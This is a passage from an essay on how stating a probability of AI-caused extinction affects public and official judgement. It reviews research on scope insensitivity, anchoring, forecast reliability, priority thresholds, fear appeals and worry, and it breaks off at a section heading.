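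Other participants received altered versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterilization. In the third, participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could have a long future only if it avoided extinction. In the fourth, they read that survivors would eventually recover and their descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

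| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. Every change raised the share significantly in both countries, except sterilization in the US sample. Among people who work on or care most about existential risk, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, although that group had only 28 people.

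Most participants gave the same answer as someone who felt every death equally. That person would also say that the first difference is greater, because 80% of humanity is 6.4 billion people and the remaining 20% is 1.6 billion. The answers are therefore not evidence of psychic numbing. They left out the future, and a sentence or two about it changed many of them. Participants also cared about preventing extinction. In a separate US sample, people rated how strongly humanity needs to prevent it at 6 out of 7 on average.

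Citing a larger death toll would probably do little to make extinction seem worse than a catastrophe that kills most people. Describing what humanity would lose is more promising, and a warning can do this with or without giving a probability.

### Seeing two sizes side by side

In the bird study, people who read about 2,000 birds did not know that others were reading about 200,000. Psychologists call this separate evaluation, in which a person judges one option alone. In joint evaluation, a person judges two or more options together. A death toll, like a very small probability, is hard to judge alone, and a second toll gives people something to compare it with.

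In their third study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. The students answered for three diseases on separate pages, and 65% required more lives to be saved when the disease was deadlier. Among these students, the median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. They were in effect willing to pay about $1,100 per life saved for the first disease and $100 for the second.

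The same students then ranked three treatments side by side. One would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the third 20,000 of 290,000. Now most students preferred the treatments that saved more lives, and only 16% ranked them by the proportion saved. Besides comparing the treatments, the students were also told this time how many people each would save, and that information alone could have drawn their attention from the size of the disease to the lives saved.

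Joint evaluation also seems to change what people say more than what they feel. In the first refugee study, 22 students said, when asked directly, that saving 4,500 lives was equally good in either camp, but they had rated the small-camp program higher when comparing each program with roads or jobs. In the second study, every student rated both large and small camps, one page at a time, and the students still favored the small ones.

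Researchers disagree about whether surveys should show each person one level of harm or several to find out what people really value. In a foreword to the second edition of the bird study, co-author Kevin Boyle argues that showing people only one level demands more of them than ordinary shopping does, because shoppers can compare products. Daniel Kahneman objected that researchers had missed scope insensitivity because they showed the same people several levels. Someone who has just offered $80 to save 2,000 birds can easily see that saving 200,000 should be worth more, and may raise the offer to be consistent.

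Most people who hear a warning about AI aren't given a smaller catastrophe to compare it with. A writer could supply one, for example by saying that extinction would kill a thousand times as many people as a pandemic that killed 8 million.

Whether people see one version of a warning or both also matters when testing if a stated probability reduces urgency. If the same people read a warning with "10%" and then without it, they will notice that only the number differs and may adjust their answers to what they think it should mean. Giving each version to different people is closer to how the public receives such warnings.

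## The stated number as an anchor and as a sign of expertise

Most people have never had a reason to estimate the chance of human extinction, so when a researcher says 10%, they may have no other figure in mind. Their own estimates may move toward it unintentionally, as happens with many numbers people have just considered, or they may adopt it deliberately because the researcher seems knowledgeable. The anchoring claim holds only if one of these happens and the new estimate changes how people feel or what they do.

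### How anchoring works

In the classic experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The typical estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

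Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust it toward something more plausible, and stop too soon. Someone who starts from 65 moves down until a number first seems reasonable, and someone who starts from 10 moves up, so they end at opposite ends of the plausible range. On a rival account, selective accessibility, considering an anchor makes people think of reasons it might be right. People who consider whether AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would think of ways it could, and would still have those in mind when they give their own estimate.

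Neither account has done well in recent tests. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, report that earlier experiments had contradicted selective accessibility. They tested adjustment by limiting people's time, which should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. In four experiments with 898 participants, time limits made no detectable difference. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 participants, found stronger anchoring under cognitive load (when people's minds were partly occupied). Its results fit adjustment better than selective accessibility. If adjustment is right, a stated 10% can change people's estimates without giving them any new reason to expect a catastrophe.

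The anchoring effect is very reliable. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, had 36 groups of participants estimate four quantities, including the population of Chicago. People who first read that it was more than 200,000 guessed about 1 million on average, while those who read that it was less than 5 million guessed about 3 million. The higher anchor produced significantly higher estimates for all four quantities in all 36 groups, with overall effects between d = 1.2 and d = 2.4.

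*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports a smaller but still large average effect of about 0.8, even though many of the anchors were arbitrary. Anchoring is weaker or absent when the number is random or when people merely happen to see it. A researcher's estimate of extinction risk isn't random, so it should be a strong anchor. But participants in most of these experiments had to compare the anchor with an estimate of their own, and someone who scrolls past "10%" may never do that.

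The metastudy also found that anchors had larger effects when they were more extreme or more informative. A 99% estimate is more extreme than a 10% one, but many listeners would also find it less informative, so it is unclear which would move them further. The anchor's precision hardly mattered, which suggests that "10.3%" would anchor listeners about as strongly as "10%".

### Estimates can change when decisions don't

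In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) asked 191 physicians in Iowa to estimate the chance that hypothetical patients had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and then to choose a treatment plan. Doctors who had seen a low anchor put the chance at 23%, and those who had seen a high one put it at 53%. In a second experiment, 99 patients with HIV estimated how likely a partner was to become infected after a condom broke. They put the chance at 43% after a low anchor and 64% after a high one. Treatment choices, however, did not differ between the low and high anchors.

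Perhaps both estimates justified the same treatment, since a 23% chance of a potentially fatal clot is already a good reason to act. Similarly, someone who would support strict AI laws at a 1% risk of extinction will support them at 10%, and someone who would need 50% won't support them at either. The anchor may also have changed the number doctors wrote down without changing what they believed. With 191 doctors divided between two anchors, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on treatment.

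Anchors may also have little effect on what people will pay. In *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment in which an anchor had raised participants' bids by 31%, using a design much better able to detect a real effect. They estimated an increase of 3.4%, with a margin of error that included zero. If support for costly policies responds to anchors as bids do, a stated 10% risk could raise people's estimates a lot without raising their support much.

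Worry could be just as hard to change. In the electric shock experiments, the likelihood of a shock made no difference to people's physical signs of fear. A listener whose estimate of extinction risk rises from 2% to 8% may likewise be no more afraid than before.

### Who moves up and who moves down

Suppose a listener's own estimate is x, the speaker's figure is a, and the listener moves a fraction k of the way toward it:

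new estimate = x + k(a − x)

If a is 10% and k is 0.3, a person who started at 1% moves up to 3.7%, and a person who started at 50% moves down to 38%.

When members of the public estimate the chance of extinction, the median can be near 5% while the mean is much higher, because a minority give very high answers. Take ten invented people whose estimates are 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 15.3%. Suppose they all hear "10%" and each moves 30% of the way towards it. Six estimates rise, three fall and one stays the same. The median rises to 6.5%, but the mean falls to 13.7%. Whether a researcher concludes that the number made people think extinction more likely or less likely would then depend on which average they reported.

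The people who lower their estimates are those who thought the risk was highest, and they may be the most likely to donate or campaign. A figure of 10% could therefore raise the typical person's estimate while reassuring some of the most active people. The reassurance is probably limited. In the metastudy, anchors had less influence on people who thought they knew more about a subject, so committed activists might hardly change their estimates.

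### Why critics call it borrowed authority

Moving toward a stated number can be reasonable. A wheel of fortune provides no information about the United Nations, but the head of alignment science at an AI company might know something about extinction risk, so a listener who moves toward his estimate is taking advice. Whether the advice is worth taking depends on how much knowledge supports the number.

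Several critics say that putting a number on a catastrophic risk can make a guess look like an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writes that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most nontechnical people, including journalists, assume such a figure is an expert estimate backed by evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that people tend to trust a risk with a number more than one without because probabilities usually come from some sound method. Experiments can test whether numbers have this effect, and researchers have looked for such "illusions of rigor" among officials.

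The critics first argue that AI extinction has no reference class, the forecasters' term for a set of similar past cases to count. Some people have proposed the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, because impacts are purely physical events. But the future of AI also depends on inventions and political decisions that nobody knows how to model this way.

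Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have no agreed method and must rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the explanations forecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

A forecaster's track record doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who predicts elections well may have no skill at predicting extinction, and errors about very unlikely events barely affect forecasting scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast different events, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get a better Brier score, which averages the squared errors. If they forecast the same events,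 it would take roughly 100,000, still far more than most people will ever make. A forecaster could therefore say 1% when the true risk is one in a million and never make enough forecasts for their score to reveal the error.

Estimates also vary as widely as guesses would. The middle half of the AI experts in the tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Shendruk concludes that a p(doom) rests on the speaker's reputation rather than on any data. Harford adds that people often make forecasts to get attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an economic forecaster of the early twentieth century, based his method on Newton's physics. The method didn't work especially well, but he heavily advertised the forecasts that came true.

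Published estimates can become anchors for experts too. Because nobody can check a forecast of extinction, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that its published medians now give future forecasters an obvious number to start from. Experts could come to agree without learning anything new about AI.

Gold wants people at AI companies to keep warning about the risks but stop giving numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using the numbers in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. Gold's complaint also conflicts with the draining claim. King wanted to drop p(doom) because it fails to persuade people, while Gold wants to because people take it too seriously.

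### The case for keeping the number

If Hubinger had called extinction "a serious risk" instead of giving a number, he would still have been guessing from the same evidence, and readers would have taken the phrase to mean widely different probabilities.

The phrase would also have been harder to challenge. Harford describes how the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock found that many experts make predictions too vague to hold them to, such as that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis. Because Hubinger gave a figure and a time span, critics can ask why he says 10% and not 1%, compare him with other researchers, and see whether he changes the figure as AI develops.

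Unreliable forecasts don't justify ignoring the risk, either. If forecasts are too unreliable to support an estimate of 10%, they are also too unreliable to support one in a million, and a government that does nothing is acting as though the risk were small.

The critics' hardest point to answer is that nobody can score a forecast of extinction. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that approaches this problem by having AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes. According to Harford, these range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. People can observe whether the smaller disasters happen, and a forecaster who keeps predicting ones that don't is probably too pessimistic about the larger ones too. Skill at forecasting small disasters may not carry over to extinction, but an AI accident that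 kills a thousand people has more in common with extinction than an election does.

Lohn would keep using numbers, but would ask for separate ones for the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and the degree of ignorance. Suppose an analyst takes Hubinger's figure to mean 10% for and 90% against, and treats his judgment as 30% reliable, a discount that Lohn uses in an example. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 3% for and 27% against, which leaves 70% for ignorance. Extinction then has 3% support but is up to 73% plausible, since only 27% counts against it. These figures show more clearly how little anyone knows, although a speaker might worry about losing the audience's trust by admitting it.

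### Whether a range lowers trust

Speakers probably lose little trust by giving a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a statistic, such as a UK unemployment figure of 1,484,000. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". All participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

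| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal caution | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the first four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number slightly (d = 0.15) and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. The verbal caution lowered trust in the number much more (d = 0.55) and trust in the source a little (d = 0.21). In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. They considered the figure slightly less certain than other readers did but trusted it just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty does not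 undermine credibility.

Hinton gave both a range and a verbal caution when he said 10% to 20% but called such figures wild guesses. Based on these results, the caution should have reduced trust in him more than the range did. A speaker who gives a range should probably also give a central estimate, because in one of the experiments a range lowered trust in the number (d of about 0.35) only when it lacked one.

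The experiments used figures about the present or past, which officials or scientists had estimated from data, whereas extinction forecasts are about the future. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future. The ranges in the experiments were also narrower than 3% to 73%. Doubling the width of one range did not clearly reduce trust, but readers may react differently when a range covers most of the scale.

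### When experts' numbers conflict

A range from one expert suggests that the expert is unsure, while conflicting figures from several experts suggest that some of them are wrong. Shendruk and Field list public estimates from near zero to 99%, and the tournament and the AI forecasters add two more estimates.

| Forecaster | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe from AI |
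| Superforecasters | 0.38% (median) | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI forecasters described by Harford | Below 5% | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | p(doom) |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | 10–30% | p(doom) |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Above 80% | p(doom) |
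| Eliezer Yudkowsky, author | Above 95% | p(doom) |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI researcher | 99% | Existential catastrophe from AI |

Different definitions explain only some of this difference. If AI killed everyone within a decade, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the AI forecasters must put Hubinger's event below 5%, which is less than half his figure. But agreement among AI forecasters wouldn't prove Hubinger wrong, since they may share the same biases.

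A listener who hears conflicting estimates might average them. The average of LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates is about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers, so a news report that quotes one optimist and one pessimist for balance could make extinction seem much more likely than most researchers think it is. Other listeners might trust the expert whose view is closest to their own, or decide that nobody knows and ignore all the estimates.

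Participants in the tournament spent months debating and could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Most of the public has thought about the question much less and may be easier to sway.

Field also found that some of the AI experts he surveyed regard AI as a tool that people can control, while others expect it to become an agent beyond human control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, perhaps because learning about those ideas makes people worry, or because worried people seek them out.

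The experts disagreed less about what to do than the range from zero to 99% suggests. Although 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Only about one in ten of the experts Field contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety. Still, someone who hears only the range of estimates could easily conclude that there is no expert consensus to act on, but might conclude the opposite after hearing that about three-quarters of the surveyed experts think researchers should be concerned.

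## Why believing in a risk does not make it a priority

A person can accept that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still want the government to deal with hospitals first. Priority, unlike likelihood or worry, is a ranking, so moving one problem up moves another down. The anchoring claim holds only if a higher estimate makes people more concerned, and there is little evidence that it does when urgency is measured by priority.

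### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report five studies of public views on extinction from any cause. They asked people how likely they thought extinction was, and how likely it would have to be this century before preventing it should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general" (the required likelihood).

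The 185 Americans who answered in July 2022 gave a median estimate of 5% for the likelihood of extinction, and a median of 30% for how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. For 143 people in China, surveyed in February 2023, the medians were 15% and 40%. The differences between the countries were not statistically significant. In both, most people's threshold was higher than their estimate (71% in the United States and 64% in China). By expected value, a 30% threshold means a risk has to reach 2.4 billion expected deaths before it becomes the top priority.

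People's answers changed when the question mentioned other problems. When Coleman and colleagues asked the same Americans about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. Since 71% had also implied that extinction wasn't likely enough to be the very highest priority, at least a third of the group must have contradicted themselves. The median American wanted 11% of the world's income spent on preventing extinction, compared with the 2% they thought it received.

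In March 2024, another 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. On average, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead only of transportation and car crashes. The rankings varied more for extinction than for any other issue, so some people probably put it near the top while many put it near the bottom. The public probably does not want a ninth of the world's income spent on a problem it ranks below law and order. When people judge extinction alone, almost any answer that expresses strong concern seems reasonable.

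A low ranking isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone may think it more important to relieve suffering that is certainly happening now than to protect humanity's future. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not closely examine how much weight people give to those already alive.

### Hearing "10%" with a threshold of 30%

Suppose Dana thinks extinction has a 5% chance this century and would make it her top priority at 30%. If she hears a researcher say 10% and moves 30% of the way toward that figure, her new estimate is 6.5%. Even if she adopts the researcher's figure, she is still 20 percentage points short of her threshold. The warning would make extinction her top priority only if her threshold lay between her old and new estimates, for example at 8% if she adopted the 10% figure.

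This comparison is complicated because Hubinger's 10% covers one decade, while the required likelihood covers a century. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the total would pass 30% in about 34 years, so by her own standard Dana should make AI the top priority. But few listeners will do this calculation, and the risk may not stay constant.

A threshold could also explain how a number reduces urgency. If Dana hears "10%" and not just "AI could kill us all," she can compare it with her 30% threshold and conclude that the problem is serious but not serious enough to come first. But both the anchoring claim and the draining claim work this way only if people set priorities by comparing an estimate with a threshold. Coleman and colleagues ran two experiments that cast doubt on whether they do.

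### Lower thresholds and the same priorities

In the first experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Coleman and colleagues expected the comparison to make people notice how much worse extinction would be. All participants then rated how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five other issues, such as healthcare and homelessness, from −3 (strongly favor the other issue) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction).

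In the second experiment, 568 Americans answered similar questions, some after 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. The training used examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. About 85% answered at least two of three practice problems correctly, and the researchers told them to apply the method to the questions about extinction.

| Experiment | Group | Median required likelihood | Share requiring more than they estimated | Average priority score |
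|---|---|---|---|---|
| City question | Control | 20% | 75% | 0.54 |
| City question | Asked about the city first | 9.5% | 63% | 0.64 |
| Expected value | Control | 22% | 61% | −0.68 |
| Expected value | Trained | 20% | 77% | −0.69 |

The city question halved the threshold but did not significantly change priorities. The training changed neither the threshold nor priorities, but it lowered the median estimate of the likelihood of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more people's estimates fell below their own threshold than before. Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the training to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or may hold priorities that are hard to change.

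The city experiment is weaker evidence for fixed priorities than it appears. Only an additional 12% or so of participants met their own threshold after the city question. If each of them had moved one point toward extinction on the priority scale, the average would have risen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.10, which could be due to chance but is also about what such an effect would produce. Some participants may also have lowered their threshold just to be consistent with their answer about the city.

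The context of a question may affect priorities more than a lesson in probability does. The two experiments' control groups differed by 1.2 points in their priority scores, far more than either intervention changed scores, although both groups came from the same recruitment website about two months apart. Everyone in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone in the world, which may have made preventing extinction seem more important. People were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other, so there could be other explanations.

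Neither experiment gave people a probability of extinction and then measured their priorities. Both also asked about extinction in general, and people may respond differently to a single cause such as AI. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people may rely partly on their risk estimates when they set priorities, but that there is little evidence they rely mainly on those estimates.

### Voters who think extinction is likely

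A poll about AI found an even larger gap between belief and priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. About 27% said human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

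Only about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and put AI in their top two issues. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction chose AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Because these figures are calculated from rounded percentages, a gap that small may not be real. Voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to make it a leading issue, and some who chose AI may have been thinking about jobs.

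Most people take "likely" to mean well over 50%, so many of these voters probably put the risk above a 30% threshold. A belief that the risk is too small therefore can't fully explain their priorities. Some may expect extinction only in the distant future, or may have been expressing general unease about AI when they agreed that extinction was likely.

However, "don't care" in the poll's title is too strong. Someone can be very worried about AI and still choose the cost of living and healthcare when allowed only two issues. Their worry could also grow a lot without changing their answer, as long as AI stayed outside their top two.

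### Whether people run out of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a finite pool of worry, so that greater worry about one threat leaves less for others. If she is right, people worried about rent and medical bills could worry less when warned about AI. Studies by Weber and by Lorraine Whitmarsh found that concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession.

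The COVID-19 pandemic was a stronger test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who named climate change as the country's most important problem fell from 5% to 2%. But Gallup asked people to name the most important problem, not to rate how worried they were, so someone who switched from climate change to the pandemic may have been just as worried about the climate as before.

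Studies that measured worry or perceived seriousness directly mostly found little decline. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a relatively strict lockdown. Three of four ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of UK tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry. Weber co-wrote that paper, which suggests that attention to threats may be limited but finds little evidence that worry is.

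Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analyzed a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from late 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly concerned about weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported relatively little effect. One might expect the opposite, since war could crowd out other worries even more than a pandemic does. The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war increased their concern. People who tend to worry may report both more harm from the war and more fear of bad weather, and the war has also damaged Ukraine's environment.

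The evidence is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, and an experiment in which reminding Europeans of COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced their support for climate policies. A new threat may therefore affect what people want governments to do about climate change even when it barely affects how worried they are about it.

Limited attention explains The Argument's poll better than limited worry does. Voters can believe that AI may end humanity but rarely think about it, and so prioritize issues they deal with every week. Attention can also affect how serious a threat seems. In research described by CU Boulder, people rated an environmental hazard as more severe after focusing on it just a few times for a few seconds. If the same is true of AI, a stated probability could make AI risk a higher priority by bringing it news coverage,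 whatever people think of the number. The effect would probably fade as coverage declined.

### Whether extinction feels too far away

Psychological distance is the sense that a danger is far away in time or place, or mainly affects other people. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, explains the poll in a similar way, saying that AI's dangers remain theoretical for voters who don't see its effects in their own lives. He expects opinion to change quickly if they do, and compares this with the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. Polls had not shown how strongly voters would react to that until it happened. Voters in the same AI poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but did not oppose banning it in software engineering and manufacturing, which The Argument describes as the two most exposed to AI.

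Researchers have tested whether making a threat feel closer increases action on climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 messages and exercises in an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations* instead. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media.

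Finally, participants could plant up to eight real trees. To plant each one, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The task was tedious, and participants could stop at any time, so it measured whether they would make an effort rather than just say they cared.

One exercise tried to make climate change feel less psychologically distant. Participants read about recent disasters in their own region, chose which parts of their lives climate change would affect, and wrote about the consequences for their family and community. Average belief in climate change was already about 86 on a 100-point scale, which left little room for it to rise. The exercise raised it by 2.3 points, more than any other intervention, but these participants planted fewer trees than the control group.

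Real events may not help much either. Evensen and colleagues asked whether people had heard about wildfires in Australia, melting glaciers, and storms and flooding in the UK. Having heard about these events did not correlate significantly with a change in how serious people thought climate change was.

Distance is therefore only a partial explanation. Saying "within ten years" instead of "this century" makes extinction feel closer, which may strengthen belief in the risk a little, but the climate results give no reason to expect people to do more about it. AI may also affect people's jobs long before it threatens their lives. A voter who loses a job to AI could make AI their top issue without becoming any more interested in preventing extinction.

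### Whether a warning needs a remedy

People may also give a risk low priority because they see no way to reduce it. Psychologists divide efficacy beliefs into response efficacy, the belief that an effective response exists, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker who believes that quitting prevents cancer but doesn't believe they can quit has high response efficacy and low self-efficacy.

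The communication researcher Kim Witte made efficacy central to the extended parallel process model, published in 1992. In this model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems serious, they consider efficacy, meaning whether they can do anything about it. Those who think they can will try to reduce the danger, while those who think they can't will try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or rejecting the message. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who convince themselves that they can text safely.

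The model predicts that telling people "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" will lead to denial if the speaker doesn't suggest anything to do about it and listeners can't think of anything themselves. In that case, a more frightening number would make denial worse.

Tests of fear appeals, messages meant to persuade people by frightening them, contradict part of this prediction. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people, mostly from studies of health. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior toward what the message recommended (d = 0.29). The effect was larger (d = 0.43) for messages stating that the recommended action would work or that people could carry it out. Messages without such a statement were about half as effective (d = 0.21), but they did not backfire on average.

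Some studies did find the reversal the model predicts. In one about bulimia, the effect was 1.40 with high efficacy and −0.60 with low efficacy, though each comparison had only 22 people. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals reliably made things worse. But in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, more frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. If this applies to AI, describing extinction in more alarming detail may add little once people are afraid.

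*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a later meta-analysis, examined the two parts of efficacy separately. It combined 158 comparisons, many of them from the earlier meta-analysis, involving 19,736 people. Fear appeals had more effect on intentions and behavior when people were told that the recommended action would work, but telling them that they could carry it out made no detectable difference. Only one of the 84 papers varied the two kinds of information independently, so it is too early to conclude that self-efficacy doesn't matter.

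Critics still argue that fear appeals cause defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. There is also less evidence about how these appeals affect behavior than about how they affect attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study a fear appeal made no difference.

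The larger problem for AI is that most health messages concern dangers people already know how to reduce. Smokers who see a diseased lung in an advertisement already know they should quit. A warning about AI can leave readers with no idea what to do, which is closer to the situation the model describes. The nearest test comes from messages saying that the recommended action would not work, but Bigsby and Albarracín had only 17 such comparisons and found no significant effect in either direction.

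In the first US survey by Coleman and colleagues, 92% said humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. When other participants rated who could make a meaningful difference, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8, companies 4.9, and typical citizens only 3.0. Coleman and colleagues note that people may still doubt that anyone knows which actions would work, or may think extinction is inevitable in the long run.

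These answers suggest that a low sense of efficacy explains inaction better than it explains low priority. Someone who thinks governments could prevent extinction may see little point in writing to one, but has no reason to leave prevention off a list of what governments should do. *Credible Threat* found that people who saw climate change or the coronavirus as a greater threat also supported more government spending on research to reduce it, even when the analysis controlled for beliefs about efficacy.

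Someone who states a 10% risk should probably also name a response, such as a particular law, and explain why it would lower the risk. This would address the complaint that p(doom) makes the risk seem fixed. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for messages that recommended doing something once and 0.21 for those that recommended doing it repeatedly, so a single act may be easier to encourage than a lasting commitment.

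### Doom messages and tree planting

Vlasceanu and colleagues' climate experiment also tested a message of doom. Participants saw photographs and read that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who feared only rising seas and starving polar bears was "barely scratching the surface" of the possible terrors.

The message raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, the largest increase of any intervention. But it also reduced the number of trees they planted, and it lowered support for climate policies among people who began with low or moderate belief in climate change. Whether the message appeared to work therefore depended on which outcome was measured.

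Despair is one possible reason for the fall in tree planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that planting a few trees may have seemed futile after participants read about such a large catastrophe, which would fit the extended parallel process model. But the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have had less time or patience left for the task. After the researchers adjusted for the time taken, some interventions still reduced planting, while five others now increased it. The task was also better at detecting decreases than increases, because about half of the participants planted all eight trees.

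The experiment compared people who read the doom message, which gave no probability of catastrophe, with people who read nothing about the dangers of climate change. It therefore can't show what adding "10%" to an alarming message would do. It does suggest caution about judging a warning's effectiveness by online reactions. A post saying AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could spread widely without persuading many of the people who share it to call their representatives.

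## How officials respond to numerical probabilities

Members of the public can do little about a 10% risk of extinction from AI beyond putting pressure on their government. Officials can restrict AI companies or pay for safety research, and many of them handle uncertain forecasts as part of their work. That experience might help them use a number sensibly, or it might lead them to trust the number too much, as critics of p(doom) fear.

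Most of the direct evidence comes from national security, where officials have often avoided numbers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives the example of General Stanley McChrystal, who asked President Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan in 2009. McChrystal said this offered "the best prospect for success" but did not say how likely success was. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Officials who defend avoiding numbers argue that a percentage makes a guess look more rigorous than it is.

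### Words or percentages in a hostage rescue

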